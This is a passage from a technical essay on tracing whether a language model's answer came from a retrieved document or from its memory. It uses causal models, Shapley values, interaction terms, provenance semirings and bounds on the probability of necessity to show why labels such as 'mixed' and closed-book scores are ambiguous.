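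In Model 1, one change (setting memory to 0) makes the answer depend on the document, so the document's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Memory's degree is 1/2 for the same reason. Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so these values are not shares of the credit. When six voters win 6–5, for example, each has a degree of 1, for a total of six.

The number also depends on how we count sources. Suppose a search component returns ten passages that all contain the sentence about Paris, and the model knows the fact as well. If each passage has its own variable, we have to remove all ten before the answer depends on memory, so memory's degree falls to 1/11. If we treat "the retrieved passages" as one variable, memory's degree goes back up to 1/2, even though the language model hasn't changed.

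In Model 2, memory's degree is 0, but the document's is less clear. For the two stones, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0. Their formal definition, applied literally, gives Suzy 1, because we can hold "Billy's stone hits" at its actual value of 0, which doesn't count as a change, and whether the bottle breaks then depends on her throw. To get 1/2, we have to exclude the situation in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly aimed stone still misses, which Chockler and Halpern say we may want to do.

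The corresponding situation in Model 2 is a network that has memorized the fact, has no document and fails to recall the fact. Language models often fail to recall facts they have memorized, so there is less reason to exclude this situation, and 1 seems the better figure for the document.

### The choice of variables

Model 1 and Model 2 give the same answers to the same inputs, but under most of the definitions, memory's causal status differs between them. That status therefore depends on the steps between the inputs and the answer, and on whether the causal model includes them. Leaving reading and recall out of Model 2 and simplifying gives answer = document OR memory, which is Model 1.

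Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a causal model, and they call this a feature, "not a bug". A dispute about causes becomes a dispute about which model better represents the part of the world we care about, and they think people in court already argue this way. We usually know enough about the mechanism behind thrown stones or forest fires to choose a model, but for a language model, we are still trying to find out whether Model 1 or Model 2 is the right one.

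A modeller can also change which events count as causes by adding a variable. Halpern considers a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. The equation is fire = lightning OR match, as in Model 1. He then adds a variable for "match without lightning" and rewrites the equation as fire = lightning OR (match without lightning). The fire burns in exactly the same cases as before. But "match without lightning" was 0, because lightning struck, and if we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. So the lightning is now the only cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

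We can do the same to Model 1. If we add a variable for "memory without document", the document becomes the only cause of "Paris". If we add "document without memory" instead, memory becomes the only cause. If we add both variables and a third for "document and memory together", each source becomes a cause under the modified definition, rather than just part of one.

Halpern defends such results by arguing that the variables we include show what we care about. That may be reasonable when we ask whether lightning was involved, but when we ask where an answer came from, it would let the modeller determine the finding by choosing the variables.

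Their own account of equations suggests a limit, because each equation is supposed to stand for a mechanism that someone could alter separately. In Model 2, recall would have to be a real process in the network that a researcher could turn off without changing the rest. A network that copies and recalls at the same time need not have a component that works only when memory acts alone. If it has none, "memory without document" describes the inputs, and no one could intervene on it separately. I would exclude such variables from a causal model of provenance, even though the formal definitions permit them.

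Even with that limit, adding variables can change a verdict. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that this happens only when the new variables change the paths between cause and effect. If we give Model 1 a reading variable that follows the document and a recall variable that follows memory, we only add a stop on each existing path, so the verdicts stay the same. Model 2's verdicts differ because it has an extra path, from the document through reading to recall. To show how unstable verdicts can be in principle, *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs an endless series of causal models, each an extension of the one before, in which the same event is alternately a cause and not a cause.

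The verdict also depends on which values a variable can take. Suppose the document can be missing, true or false, and the network repeats whatever the document says, using memory only if the document is missing. This case has the same structure as the major and the sergeant. Under the original definition, memory is a cause of "Paris", because the answer depends on memory once we set the document to "missing". Under the modified definition and Beckers's, only the document is a cause. In *A Closer Look at Trumping*, Bernstein argues that the supposed differences between the underlying processes make such cases either early preemption or overdetermination, not a separate kind of causation.

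### Does preemption need proof?

Dyrkolbotn objects to the way these theories separate preemption from overdetermination. In one version of his poisoning case, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. Under the modified definition, Julie is a cause of his death, since he would have lived if she had given him nothing. Jane is not part of a cause, because any combination that includes her must also include Julie, who is already a cause by herself. If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, changing her action alone would not have saved Bob, since two halves make a lethal dose. Jane and Julie would then form the cause together, even though their actions and the poison's effect on Bob are the same in both versions.

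The objection applies to a network that only half remembers the answer, but not to the strict redundant case, where each source is enough alone. For example, suppose a network answers "Paris" when its total evidence reaches 1. A clear document provides 1, and a vague document or a faint memory provides 0.5. The network has a clear document and a faint memory. If the alternatives include having no document, the document is the only cause, because without it the total is 0.5. If the only alternative is a vague document, the total would still reach 1, so the document and memory are a cause only as a pair. Whether memory played a part would then depend on which other documents the experimenter considered. Beckers's 2021 definition has the same problem, since under it memory is a cause only when the vague document is the only alternative.

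Dyrkolbotn argues that the modified definition excludes Jane because its third condition removes superfluous elements, not because anything stopped her poison from working. He proposes that we treat something as a cause if it would have been decisive had some of the recognised causes been different, unless a further variable, not itself a cause, shows that it was preempted. There is such a variable for Billy, whose stone never hit the bottle, but none for Jane. The original definition counts Jane as a cause, but Dyrkolbotn rejects it as too permissive on other grounds. He knew of no widely accepted theory in this tradition that satisfied his principle.

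Halpern had discussed a similar case two years earlier. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause. Halpern concedes that the right answer is unclear and that the law would typically treat the second company as a contributing cause. He suggests handling this with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, which averages degrees of responsibility over the situations that an agent thinks possible. This could serve as a reply to Dyrkolbotn, but it doesn't help much with provenance, because blame depends on what someone could have expected and we want to know what happened in the network.

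Dyrkolbotn's principle seems right as a rule of evidence. In Model 2, memory is shown to be preempted by the fact that recall was 0. Without such an observation, a document in the prompt gives us no reason to say that memory was idle. But the principle doesn't rule out badly chosen variables. "Memory without document" is also 0 in the redundant case and isn't a cause, so it would count as proof of preemption even though nothing in the network was blocked.

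### Facts and words

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual cause is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that it is useful. The choice of definition matters little for Model 1, because everyone agrees that the answer would stay the same if either source were removed, but not if both were. Calling each source "a cause" or "part of a cause" doesn't change this, and Halpern later suggested treating the two expressions as synonyms. If we do, the original, modified and step-by-step NESS definitions agree about both models. The disagreement about Jane is also partly about words, because Dyrkolbotn uses "cause" to mean anything that contributed.

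Whether a network works like Model 1 or Model 2 is a question of fact. Suppose we give Model 1 a recall variable that follows memory. During the open-book run, recall is 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. If we remove the document and hold recall at the value it had in that run, Model 1 still answers "Paris" and Model 2 doesn't. People who disagree about the meaning of "cause" should still expect the same result for each model.

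## Why the label "mixed" keeps splitting

When an answer could have come from the document or from memory, an annotator who has to fill in a "source" column may write "mixed", "both" or "hybrid". A *mixed label* is any label saying that an answer came from both document and memory without saying how they combined. It looks like one more option beside "document" and "memory", but it can name at least seven situations:

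- Either source is enough. The document says that Paris is the capital of France, and the model already knows it.
- Both sources are necessary. The document says only that the capital is the city with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to recall which city that is.
- One source preempts the other. The model finds "Paris" in the document, and this stops it from recalling the word.
- Both sources raise the answer's probability. "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 from memory and 0.99 once the document is there.
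- Different words come from different sources. In "Paris, on the Seine", the city comes from the document and the river from memory.
- Repeated samples differ. In ten runs, the model copies "Paris" from the document seven times and recalls it three times.
- The annotator can't tell. The document contains "Paris", the model also gives it closed-book, and there is nothing else to go on.

Several of these senses of "mixed" can apply to the same answer. For the plain question about France, either the document or the model's memory is enough. Reading the document may prevent recall, and the document may still make the answer slightly more likely. The annotator may be unable to tell which source the model used.

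Some kinds of mixed case divide further. If either source is enough, the case may be overdetermination or preemption. If both are necessary, the document may supply a step in the reasoning, as the sentence about the Eiffel Tower does, or it may only cue the model to recall something it otherwise couldn't.

Two annotators can both label an answer "mixed" and mean incompatible things. One may mean that the model needed both sources, and the other that either was enough. They would then disagree about whether the model would still give the same answer if the document were deleted.

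### Published labels describe the sources

Researchers have proposed more specific labels. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced EchoQA, a test of whether models use what they learned in training when the prompt contains other information. It sorts documents into four types, illustrated with a model that has learned that the earth is spherical. A *supportive* document says the same thing. A *complementary* document says that Z-man was born on earth, and the question asks for the shape of Z-man's planet. A *conflicting* document says that the earth is flat, and an *irrelevant* one says that it orbits the sun.

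"Supportive" and "complementary" are more useful labels than "mixed" because they separate cases where either source should be enough from cases where both should be necessary. But Cheng and colleagues assign the label before they test the model with the document, so the result can't change it. They first question the model without the document, discard the facts it gets wrong, and write a document that bears the chosen relation to a fact it got right. Human reviewers found that more than 95% of the questions and documents fitted the intended type, but they didn't check how a model used them.

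A model can rely on the document even when a question is labelled "complementary". On one set of complementary questions, about invented animals and plants, Llama 3.1-70B answered "unknown" to 24% without a document and 63% with the complementary one. GPT-4o's rate rose from 36% to 60%, while the rate for OpenAI's o1 fell from 66% to 46%. Cheng and colleagues then read 200 cases in which Llama had been right without the document and wrong with it. In 93.5% of them, it had relied on the document and the answer options, even answering that the information was insufficient. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may combine sources better, but the questions would still be labelled "complementary".

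The label "mixed" is also sometimes wrong, because memory alone is enough to answer a question that was supposed to require both sources. Without the document, a model could still work out the answer from the invented name, since a "dogcat" presumably resembles dogs and cats.

Cheng and colleagues left the supportive type (the redundant case) out of their main results, mostly because it is hard to tell which source the model uses. Another reason was that models did well on it, with 93–99% accuracy on single-fact questions.

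Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UniKnow*, sort questions into four scenarios by whether each source has enough relevant information to answer. They want the model to follow the document in *conflict* and *external-only*, use memory in *parametric-only*, and decline to answer in *unknown*, so the labels indicate which source a model *should* use. None of the four scenarios covers questions where the sources agree. Kim and colleagues include such examples in their training data so that a model doesn't lose the ability to answer them, but leave them out of the analysis.

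They also ask each question ten times without a document. They count the model as knowing the answer if at least seven responses are correct, and as not knowing it if none are. They label questions with one to six correct responses "undefined" and assign them to no scenario. This removes many of the questions that a model might answer from memory in one run but need the document for in the next.

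| What the sources offer | EchoQA | UniKnow |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer from each | Supportive | No scenario |
| An answer only from both together | Complementary | No scenario |
| An answer from the document only | Outside the four types | External-only |
| An answer from memory only | Irrelevant | Parametric-only |
| A different answer from each | Conflicting | Conflict |
| No answer from either | Outside the four types | Unknown |

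Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, come closer to describing what happened, because their definitions compare the model's final answer with the answers from memory and from the document. If all three match, they label the case *supportive*. They also add a fifth label, *knowledge suppression*, for cases where the two sources agree but the model gives a different answer. But all three answers would match whether the model copied the word, recalled it or did both. Their measurements inside the network, which give each word its own balance of document and memory, are a separate kind of evidence.

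There is no shared vocabulary, and having one wouldn't remove the problem. *KScope* (2025) classifies a model's knowledge as consistent, conflicting or absent, with and without a document. Under this scheme, a model's knowledge can be "conflicting" even without a document, because its own answers are divided. In EchoQA, "conflicting" means that the document contradicts the model.

A label set can also avoid "mixed" by forcing a choice between document and memory. The AttriWiki procedure trains a classifier to predict the *dominant* source from a model's internal state. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* reports that when either source alone was enough to produce the answer, the classifier chose the document 87.1% of the time. "Dominant" is ambiguous in the same way as "mixed" because it could mean the source that contributed more or the only one the model used.

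### Counting the ways sources can suffice

If we consider only which sources would be enough to produce the answer, we can list every possibility. Suppose each source is either present or absent, the answer either appears or doesn't, and adding a source never removes the answer. Then the rule that determines whether the answer appears is a *monotone Boolean function* of which sources are present. *Counting inequivalent monotone Boolean functions* (Stephen and Yusun, 2012) lists all six such functions for two inputs.

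There are six possibilities. If the answer appears without either source, it must appear in every other case too, which gives one. If it doesn't appear with both sources, it can't appear with fewer, which gives another. Otherwise it is absent without either source and present with both, and it may or may not appear with the document alone and, independently, with memory alone, which gives four more.

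| Rule | Neither | Document alone | Memory alone | Both | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No | No | No | Nobody recorded the answer |
| Document | No | Yes | No | Yes | The document names the mayor of an obscure village |
| Memory | No | No | Yes | Yes | The document is about snow, and the model knows the capital of France |
| Both necessary | No | No | No | Yes | The document mentions the city with the Eiffel Tower |
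| Either enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The document says that Paris is the capital |
| Always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "What colour was Napoleon's white horse?" |

"Never" and "always" don't depend on the sources, so we can leave them out. Two of the remaining four rules involve both sources. If one source is lost, the answer survives under the rule where either is enough, but not under the rule where both are necessary.

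With three sources, such as two passages and memory, there are 18 rules, and 15 of them involve more than one source:

| Rule for three sources | Versions |
|---|---|
| One source is enough, and the others do nothing | 3 |
| Either of two is enough, and the third does nothing | 3 |
| Two are necessary, and the third does nothing | 3 |
| Any one of the three is enough | 1 |
| All three are necessary | 1 |
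| One is enough alone, and so are the other two together | 3 |
| One is necessary, along with either of the others | 3 |
| Any two are enough | 1 |

One passage might name Paris outright, while another mentions the Eiffel Tower and leaves the model to recall the city. The first passage alone is then enough to produce the answer, and so are the second passage and memory together. With four sources there are 166 possible rules, and 162 of them involve more than one source. With six sources, such as five retrieved passages and memory, there are 7,828,352, and all but six involve more than one source.

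A short description identifies each rule, so annotators don't need seven million labels. Stephen and Yusun explain that the minimal sets of inputs that produce a "yes" determine the whole function. As in the NESS test, each set is sufficient, but would not be if any input were removed. In the example with two passages, these sets are {first passage} and {second passage, memory}.

An answer often has more than two possible sources, because documents repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one of their two collections, where the model gets 15 candidate quotations per question, 52% of the applicable questions depended on a fact that at least two quotations established independently. They distinguish such copies from *combinations*, in which several regions support the fact only jointly. So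 "either enough" and "both necessary" already occur within a single document, even without considering memory.

The count leaves out preemption, so a complete list of what "mixed" can mean would be longer. Model 1 and Model 2 in the structural equations both follow the rule "either enough", but in Model 2 reading prevents recall.

The totals of 4, 18 and 166 assume monotonicity, meaning that an added source either helps produce the answer or has no effect. This assumption excludes ten of the 16 possible rules for two inputs, and it can also fail. A document that names Tokyo can stop a model from answering "Paris", even if the model would give that answer from memory. Even irrelevant documents had this effect in Cheng and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to half of a set of questions it could answer from memory, although o1 did so for only 6%. In knowledge suppression, either source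 alone would produce the answer, but the two together don't.

### Why percentages do not help

Shares, such as 60% document and 40% memory, could replace the label "mixed". A standard way to calculate them is the *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory. This method adds the sources one at a time and credits each with the change it makes, averaged over every possible order. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates such values for retrieved documents, and notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of them.

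Let v be 1 if a set of sources produces the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the document or memory alone is enough. If we add the document first, v rises from 0 to 1, so the document gets a credit of 1. If we add it after memory, v is already 1, so it gets 0. Its average credit over the two orders is 1/2.

Now suppose the answer requires both sources. Adding the document first leaves v at 0, and adding it second raises v from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is again 1/2. Memory also averages 1/2 in both cases, so "50% document, 50% memory" can describe either an answer that each source alone would produce or one that needs both.

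*Leave-one-out* scores do tell them apart. They measure how much v falls when we remove one source and keep the other, which is the but-for test in numerical form. Each source scores 0 if either is enough and 1 if both are necessary. A third quantity, the *interaction term*, compares the effect of the two sources together with the sum of their separate effects:

> interaction = v(both) − v(document) − v(memory) + v(neither)

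The interaction between document and memory is the score with both sources, minus the scores with each source alone, plus the score with neither, where a score is 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either source is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if both are necessary.

| Rule | Shapley (document, memory) | Leave-one-out (document, memory) | Interaction |
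|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Either enough | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Both necessary | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | +1 |

The Shapley value loses the distinction because it divides the interaction equally. When v(neither) is 0, a source's Shapley value is what it achieves alone plus half the interaction. If either source is enough, that is 1 − 1/2. If both are necessary, it is 0 + 1/2. (Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does separate the cases, giving each source 1/2 in one and 1 in the other.)

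The same thing happens with probabilities. The top row below uses the earlier invented figures for "Paris", and the bottom row is another invented case.

| | Neither | Memory alone | Document alone | Both | Shapley (document, memory) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either nearly enough | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48, 0.46 | −0.88 |
| Both nearly necessary | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.48, 0.46 | +0.88 |

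In both rows, the shares are 51% for the document and 49% for memory. But if we delete the document, the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.95 in one case and to 0.07 in the other. The shares are already exact, so calculating them more accurately wouldn't help tell the two cases apart.

Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness as the but-for test when sources are redundant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three AI agents that produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so all three score 0. Each agent's Shapley value is 14/3, but it would also be 14/3 if the answer had required all three agents.

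Yuan and colleagues measured how often this weakness matters for facts that appear more than once in a document. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and masked the text the benchmark listed as evidence. For 41–56% of these questions, the answer stayed correct after that mask but became wrong when they masked every known copy of the fact. A test that removed only the listed evidence would have missed that these answers depended on the fact.

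They also ran ContextCite, a tool that estimates each passage's contribution by removing random combinations of passages. When the fact had a copy elsewhere, the listed passage scored about a third of the usual amount, and all the copies together scored about as much as one unrepeated passage. A low score here reflects the number of copies. Yuan and colleagues point out that masking either one copy or all of them doesn't show which one the model read.

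The interaction term seems the most useful of the three numbers, and there is some evidence that it works in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters planted five invented words in the Portuguese training data of a system that classifies what a speaker wants. One word decided a category alone, two were interchangeable, and two decided a category only together. For the interchangeable pair, an index that averages the interaction over many combinations of the surrounding words scored 0.901 out of 1 at identifying the type, while a Bayesian method scored 0.300.

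However, the trained system had not always learned what the experimenters planted. The expected interaction pattern appeared in every test item with interchangeable words, but in only 3–6% of the items with the pair that was supposed to work jointly. The type of evidence in the data was therefore a poor guide to how the system used it. EchoQA's labels have the same problem when they are read as descriptions of what a model did.

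The interaction term also depends on the scale. Suppose each source multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 11, whether or not the other is present. If the probability starts at 1%, either source alone raises it to 10% and both raise it to 55%, so the interaction is 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01 = +0.36. If it starts at 50%, either source alone raises it to 91.7% and both raise it to 99.2%, so the interaction is about −0.34. In log-odds, the interaction is zero in both cases. On the probability scale, the same two effects can therefore look like joint necessity or redundancy, depending on the starting probability.

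Finally, the interaction term requires a value for the document alone, which an experimenter can only infer when the model knows the fact.

### How databases record the difference

Database researchers have a notation for how a query result depends on stored rows. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) cites Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues' 2007 work for *provenance semirings*, which attach an algebraic expression to each result. Each row has a tag, such as x or y. *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) explains that multiplying tags means the rows are used together, while adding them means the rows are alternatives. A result labeled x + y therefore follows from either row alone, while one labeled xy requires both.

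*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) states this as a formal property for queries made up of logical rules. If one rule derives a result from two facts together, the result's expression is the product of the two facts' expressions. If two rules each derive the result from one of the facts, the result's expression is the sum.

With x for the document and y for memory, the redundant case is x + y, and the Eiffel Tower case is xy. The notation can also hold more detail than we usually need. Suppose a result follows from row x in two ways, and in a third way that uses x once and y twice. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes how to simplify such expressions step by step:

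| What we keep | Expression |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2x + xy² |
| No count of repeated derivations | x + xy² |
| No count of repeated use either | x + xy |
| Only the smallest sufficient sets | x |

The last step drops xy because x is enough without y. For two tags, the expressions that can remain at this level, apart from the constants, are x, y, x + y and xy, which are the same four rules for two sources.

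Another form, *lineage*, is near the bottom of the hierarchy in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025). It merges the tags into one set for both addition and multiplication, so x + y and xy both become {x, y}. A mixed label likewise records which sources were involved but not how they combined.

The notation is worth borrowing, but a language model doesn't come with the rules needed to compute the expression. A database system can compute it because someone wrote a query that specifies how the rows combine. The expression x + y also doesn't show which alternative produced the result. A program that stopped searching once it found row x would return the same result without reaching row y, and the expression for the query would still be x + y.

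### Shared and combined information

*Partial information decomposition* separates redundancy from joint contribution by measuring how much we can learn about a target, such as the model's answer, from each source and from several sources together. In *Bits and Pieces*, Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020) derive four parts for two sources: information that both sources share, information unique to each of them, and *synergistic* information, available only from the combination. Their example of synergy is a target that records whether two coin flips match. One coin gives no information about whether they match, so we need to see both.

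There are again 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. The counts match because a monotone Boolean function defines each part by specifying which collections of sources contain it. One answer follows one rule, but the information in a large set of answers can include all the parts at once, in different amounts. Two sources therefore give four quantities instead of one label.

Standard information theory doesn't determine those quantities because it provides only three totals, one for each source alone and one for both together, and there are four unknowns. For example, suppose every answer has two independent yes-or-no parts, each worth one bit. In one set of questions, the document settles one part and memory settles the other. In a second set, either source alone settles the first part, and the second part requires both, like the matching coins. In both sets, each source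 alone provides one bit and the two together provide two, but the first set has two unique bits and the second has one shared bit and one synergistic bit.

To choose between such cases, we also need a definition of shared information, and Gutknecht and colleagues mention heated disputes over what that definition should be. The gap between the number of equations and the number of unknowns widens with more sources. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives the number of available equations as 2ⁿ − 1 for n sources. With four sources, there are 15 equations for 166 unknowns.

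*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the *redundancy-synergy index*, which it estimates with a language model. The index is the information from all the sources together minus the sum of what each provides alone. It is positive when synergy outweighs redundancy and negative when redundancy outweighs synergy. For both sets of questions above, it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, because one set has neither redundancy nor synergy, and in the other the shared bit cancels the synergistic one. Readers also have to check the sign convention, because *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses a related measure in which positive values mean redundancy.

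Even a perfect decomposition would not show which source the model used when the two are redundant. If the document and the model's memory always give the same capital, all their information about the answer is shared, whichever one the model uses. "Shared", like "supportive", describes how the sources relate to the answer.

### What a label has to state

To make a label informative, a researcher has to specify which words it covers, since "Paris" and "on the Seine" may come from different sources, and whether it describes one run or a proportion of many. The researcher also has to list the sources being distinguished, because two copies of a fact in one document may count as one source or two, and should give the smallest sets of sources that would have been enough to produce the answer. If the label includes amounts, the researcher needs to name the scale and include the interaction between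 sources, since shares alone can't distinguish redundancy, where either source is enough, from joint necessity, where both are needed.

The label needs a separate entry for which source or sources the model used in the run, and annotators must be able to enter "unknown" there. Otherwise, annotators who can't tell will keep writing "mixed", and readers will take it as a finding about the model. The label should also show which entries were observed and which were inferred.

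For the plain question about France, the label might read: "the word 'Paris', one run; document + memory; memory tested closed-book, document inferred; what operated: unknown". For the question about the Eiffel Tower, "document × memory" would replace "document + memory". Someone about to delete the document could then see that the model would probably still answer "Paris" to the plain question but would lose the answer to the other.

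## What a correct closed-book answer does and does not show

If we take away the document about France and ask again, the model still answers "Paris". This shows that the model can produce the answer from memory. We still don't know whether it used its memory when the document was there, because that was a separate run with a different prompt.

### Two models with the same scores

Imagine two models that have learned the same facts. Model A reads whenever its prompt contains a document, and recalls otherwise. Model B recalls whenever it can, and reads otherwise. (Model A works like Model 2 in the structural equations, and Model B is Model 2 with the sources exchanged.)

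| Document naming Paris | Fact | Model A | Model B | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Known | Reads | Recalls | "Paris" |
| Present | Unknown | Reads | Reads | "Paris" |
| Absent | Known | Recalls | Recalls | "Paris" |
| Absent | Unknown | Guesses | Guesses | Wrong |

The models work differently only in the first row, and there they give the same answer. Closed-book scores come from the last two rows, where the models do the same thing, so these scores can't distinguish them, however many questions are asked. Adding the open-book score doesn't help either. Testing with a false document would distinguish the two models, but that is a different experiment with its own problems.

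### What 60% and 90% imply

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly closed-book and 90% open-book. An evaluator might attribute 60 points to memory and the other 30 to the document.

Out of every 100 questions, the model gets 60 right closed-book and 90 right open-book. Let c be the number it gets right only without the document. Then 60 − c are right in both runs, 90 − (60 − c) = 30 + c are right only with the document, and the remaining 10 − c are wrong in both. None of these counts can be negative, so c is between 0 and 10.

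| | If c = 0 | If c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 60 | 50 |
| Right only with the document | 30 | 40 |
| Right only without the document | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong in both runs | 10 | 0 |

So between 30% and 40% of the questions are right only with the document, and between 50% and 60% are right in both runs.

The same limits follow from a general result. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use three quantities that Pearl had defined earlier. Applied to the document and a correct answer, they are:

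- The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the share of correct open-book answers that would have been wrong without the document. This is the but-for test applied to a whole set of answers.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the share of closed-book failures that the document would turn into correct answers.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the share of all questions that the model gets right with the document and wrong without it.

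If "open" and "closed" are the two scores, the limits are:

> max(0, open − closed) ≤ PNS ≤ min(open, 1 − closed)
>
> PN = PNS / open
>
> PS = PNS / (1 − closed)

In the example, PNS is between 30% and 40%, PN between 33% and 44%, and PS between 75% and 100%. Dividing PNS to get PN and PS is valid because the experimenter decides which run includes the document, so nothing about a question affects whether the model gets the document.

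If we again assume monotonicity, meaning that the document never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, then c is 0 and the three values are exactly 30%, 33% and 75%. But Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found eight questions that a small Llama model answered correctly closed-book but not when it received retrieved passages. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without the passages and replied "Not enough information" with them.

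Tian and Pearl mention a legal use of these limits. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness only if it more than doubled the risk, a threshold that guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) above one half. Here the document multiplies the success rate by only 1.5, and PN can't exceed 44%. If we pick a correct open-book answer at random, the model would more likely than not have got it right without the document, but that doesn't mean the answer more likely than not came from memory.

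Real scores can leave wider ranges. *IRB* (2026) tests models on questions that software generated from Wikipedia. It reports that GPT-5 scored 41.9% closed-book and 84.9% with retrieval on the questions with English-language sources. So GPT-5 answered between 43% and 58% of these questions correctly only with the retrieved documents, and between 27% and 42% correctly in both runs.

An evaluator can run a language model afresh on the same question with and without the documents, then count exactly how many questions it answers correctly in both runs, only with the documents, only without them, and in neither run. Suppose the counts are 60, 30, 0 and 10. The model could have taken all 90 of its correct open-book answers from the documents (Model A), or 30 from the documents and 60 from memory (Model B). Pairing the runs identifies the 60 answers on which Models A and B differ, but not which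 of the two we have.

### What else changes between the runs

The two runs usually differ in their instructions as well as in the document, although the comparison assumes that only the document differs. Fasolino told the model to use its own knowledge in the closed-book prompt and to answer only from the passages in the other prompts. The model got 83.7% right closed-book and 77.6% right with the retrieved passages. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions without them.

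Fasolino concludes that the passages replace the model's memory instead of competing with it. But the model would also have declined every time if it had recalled an answer and given it only when the passages confirmed it. The experiment used one small model and 37 distinct questions, so other models may not obey the instruction so strictly. Still, the experiment shows that answering correctly when told to "use your own knowledge" doesn't guarantee that a model will answer from memory under another instruction.

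*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions they had already answered correctly closed-book, using a document edited to support a wrong answer. Fifteen systems adopted the wrong answer more often when told to treat documents as the main source of truth than when allowed to rely on prior knowledge. The average gap was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the set of questions.

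The wording of the question can matter even more. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models a false statement about a country's capital. Qwen3-14B never preferred the capital it had memorized when the prompt then asked an ordinary question, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of". The two sources conflicted in these tests, so the figures don't apply to cases where both would produce the same answer. They still show why an evaluator should keep the wording the same in both runs.

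Chance can also affect whether an answer is correct, because many systems choose their words partly at random. Fasolino ran identical prompts twice and got word-for-word identical replies in 88.4% of 147 pairs. Only one pair differed in correctness, so chance mattered little there. It matters more for a fact that the model recalls half the time. If such a question is run once with the document and once without, one pair of runs in four would be correct only with the document, even if the document had no effect.

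Some evaluators allow several attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents, which are models that run their own web searches, and counts a question as answered if any of four attempts is right. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 59% of the time. Even if it passes, we shouldn't expect it to recall the answer in any particular run with a document.

Models also differ in how readily they guess. One that declines to answer when its confidence is low will score lower than one that always gives its best guess, even if both have memorized the same facts. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that has memorized 20 answers and guesses the other 80 will get about 60 right. Its closed-book score would match the one in the example, but only a third of its correct answers could come from memory. Finding a fact in the training data would show that the model might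 have learned it, but the model could still be guessing.

### When the model fails without the document

A closed-book failure doesn't show that the memory is missing either. Sometimes the model knows the answer but doesn't give it in the form the scoring requires. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B further on medical questions and then tested it on quiz questions. Its closed-book score fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts hardly changed. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the extra training but not after. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly again.

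In other cases, the model has encoded the fact but doesn't recall it in response to the question. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder. Reasoning before answering let reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall. Rephrasing a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 tests, but those tests compared overall performance, so they could have missed individual facts that a model recalled under only one phrasing.

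The document may prompt the model to recall the answer from memory, which is the most awkward possibility for tracing provenance. In Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding, the lead-up text, typically about a hundred words, often prompted a model to recall facts that it couldn't recall from a bare question. A retrieved document may contain the same kind of lead-up as well as the answer. The model could then fail closed-book, succeed open-book, and still take the answer from memory. The document would pass the but-for test because it prompted the recall, even though the model didn't copy the answer from it.

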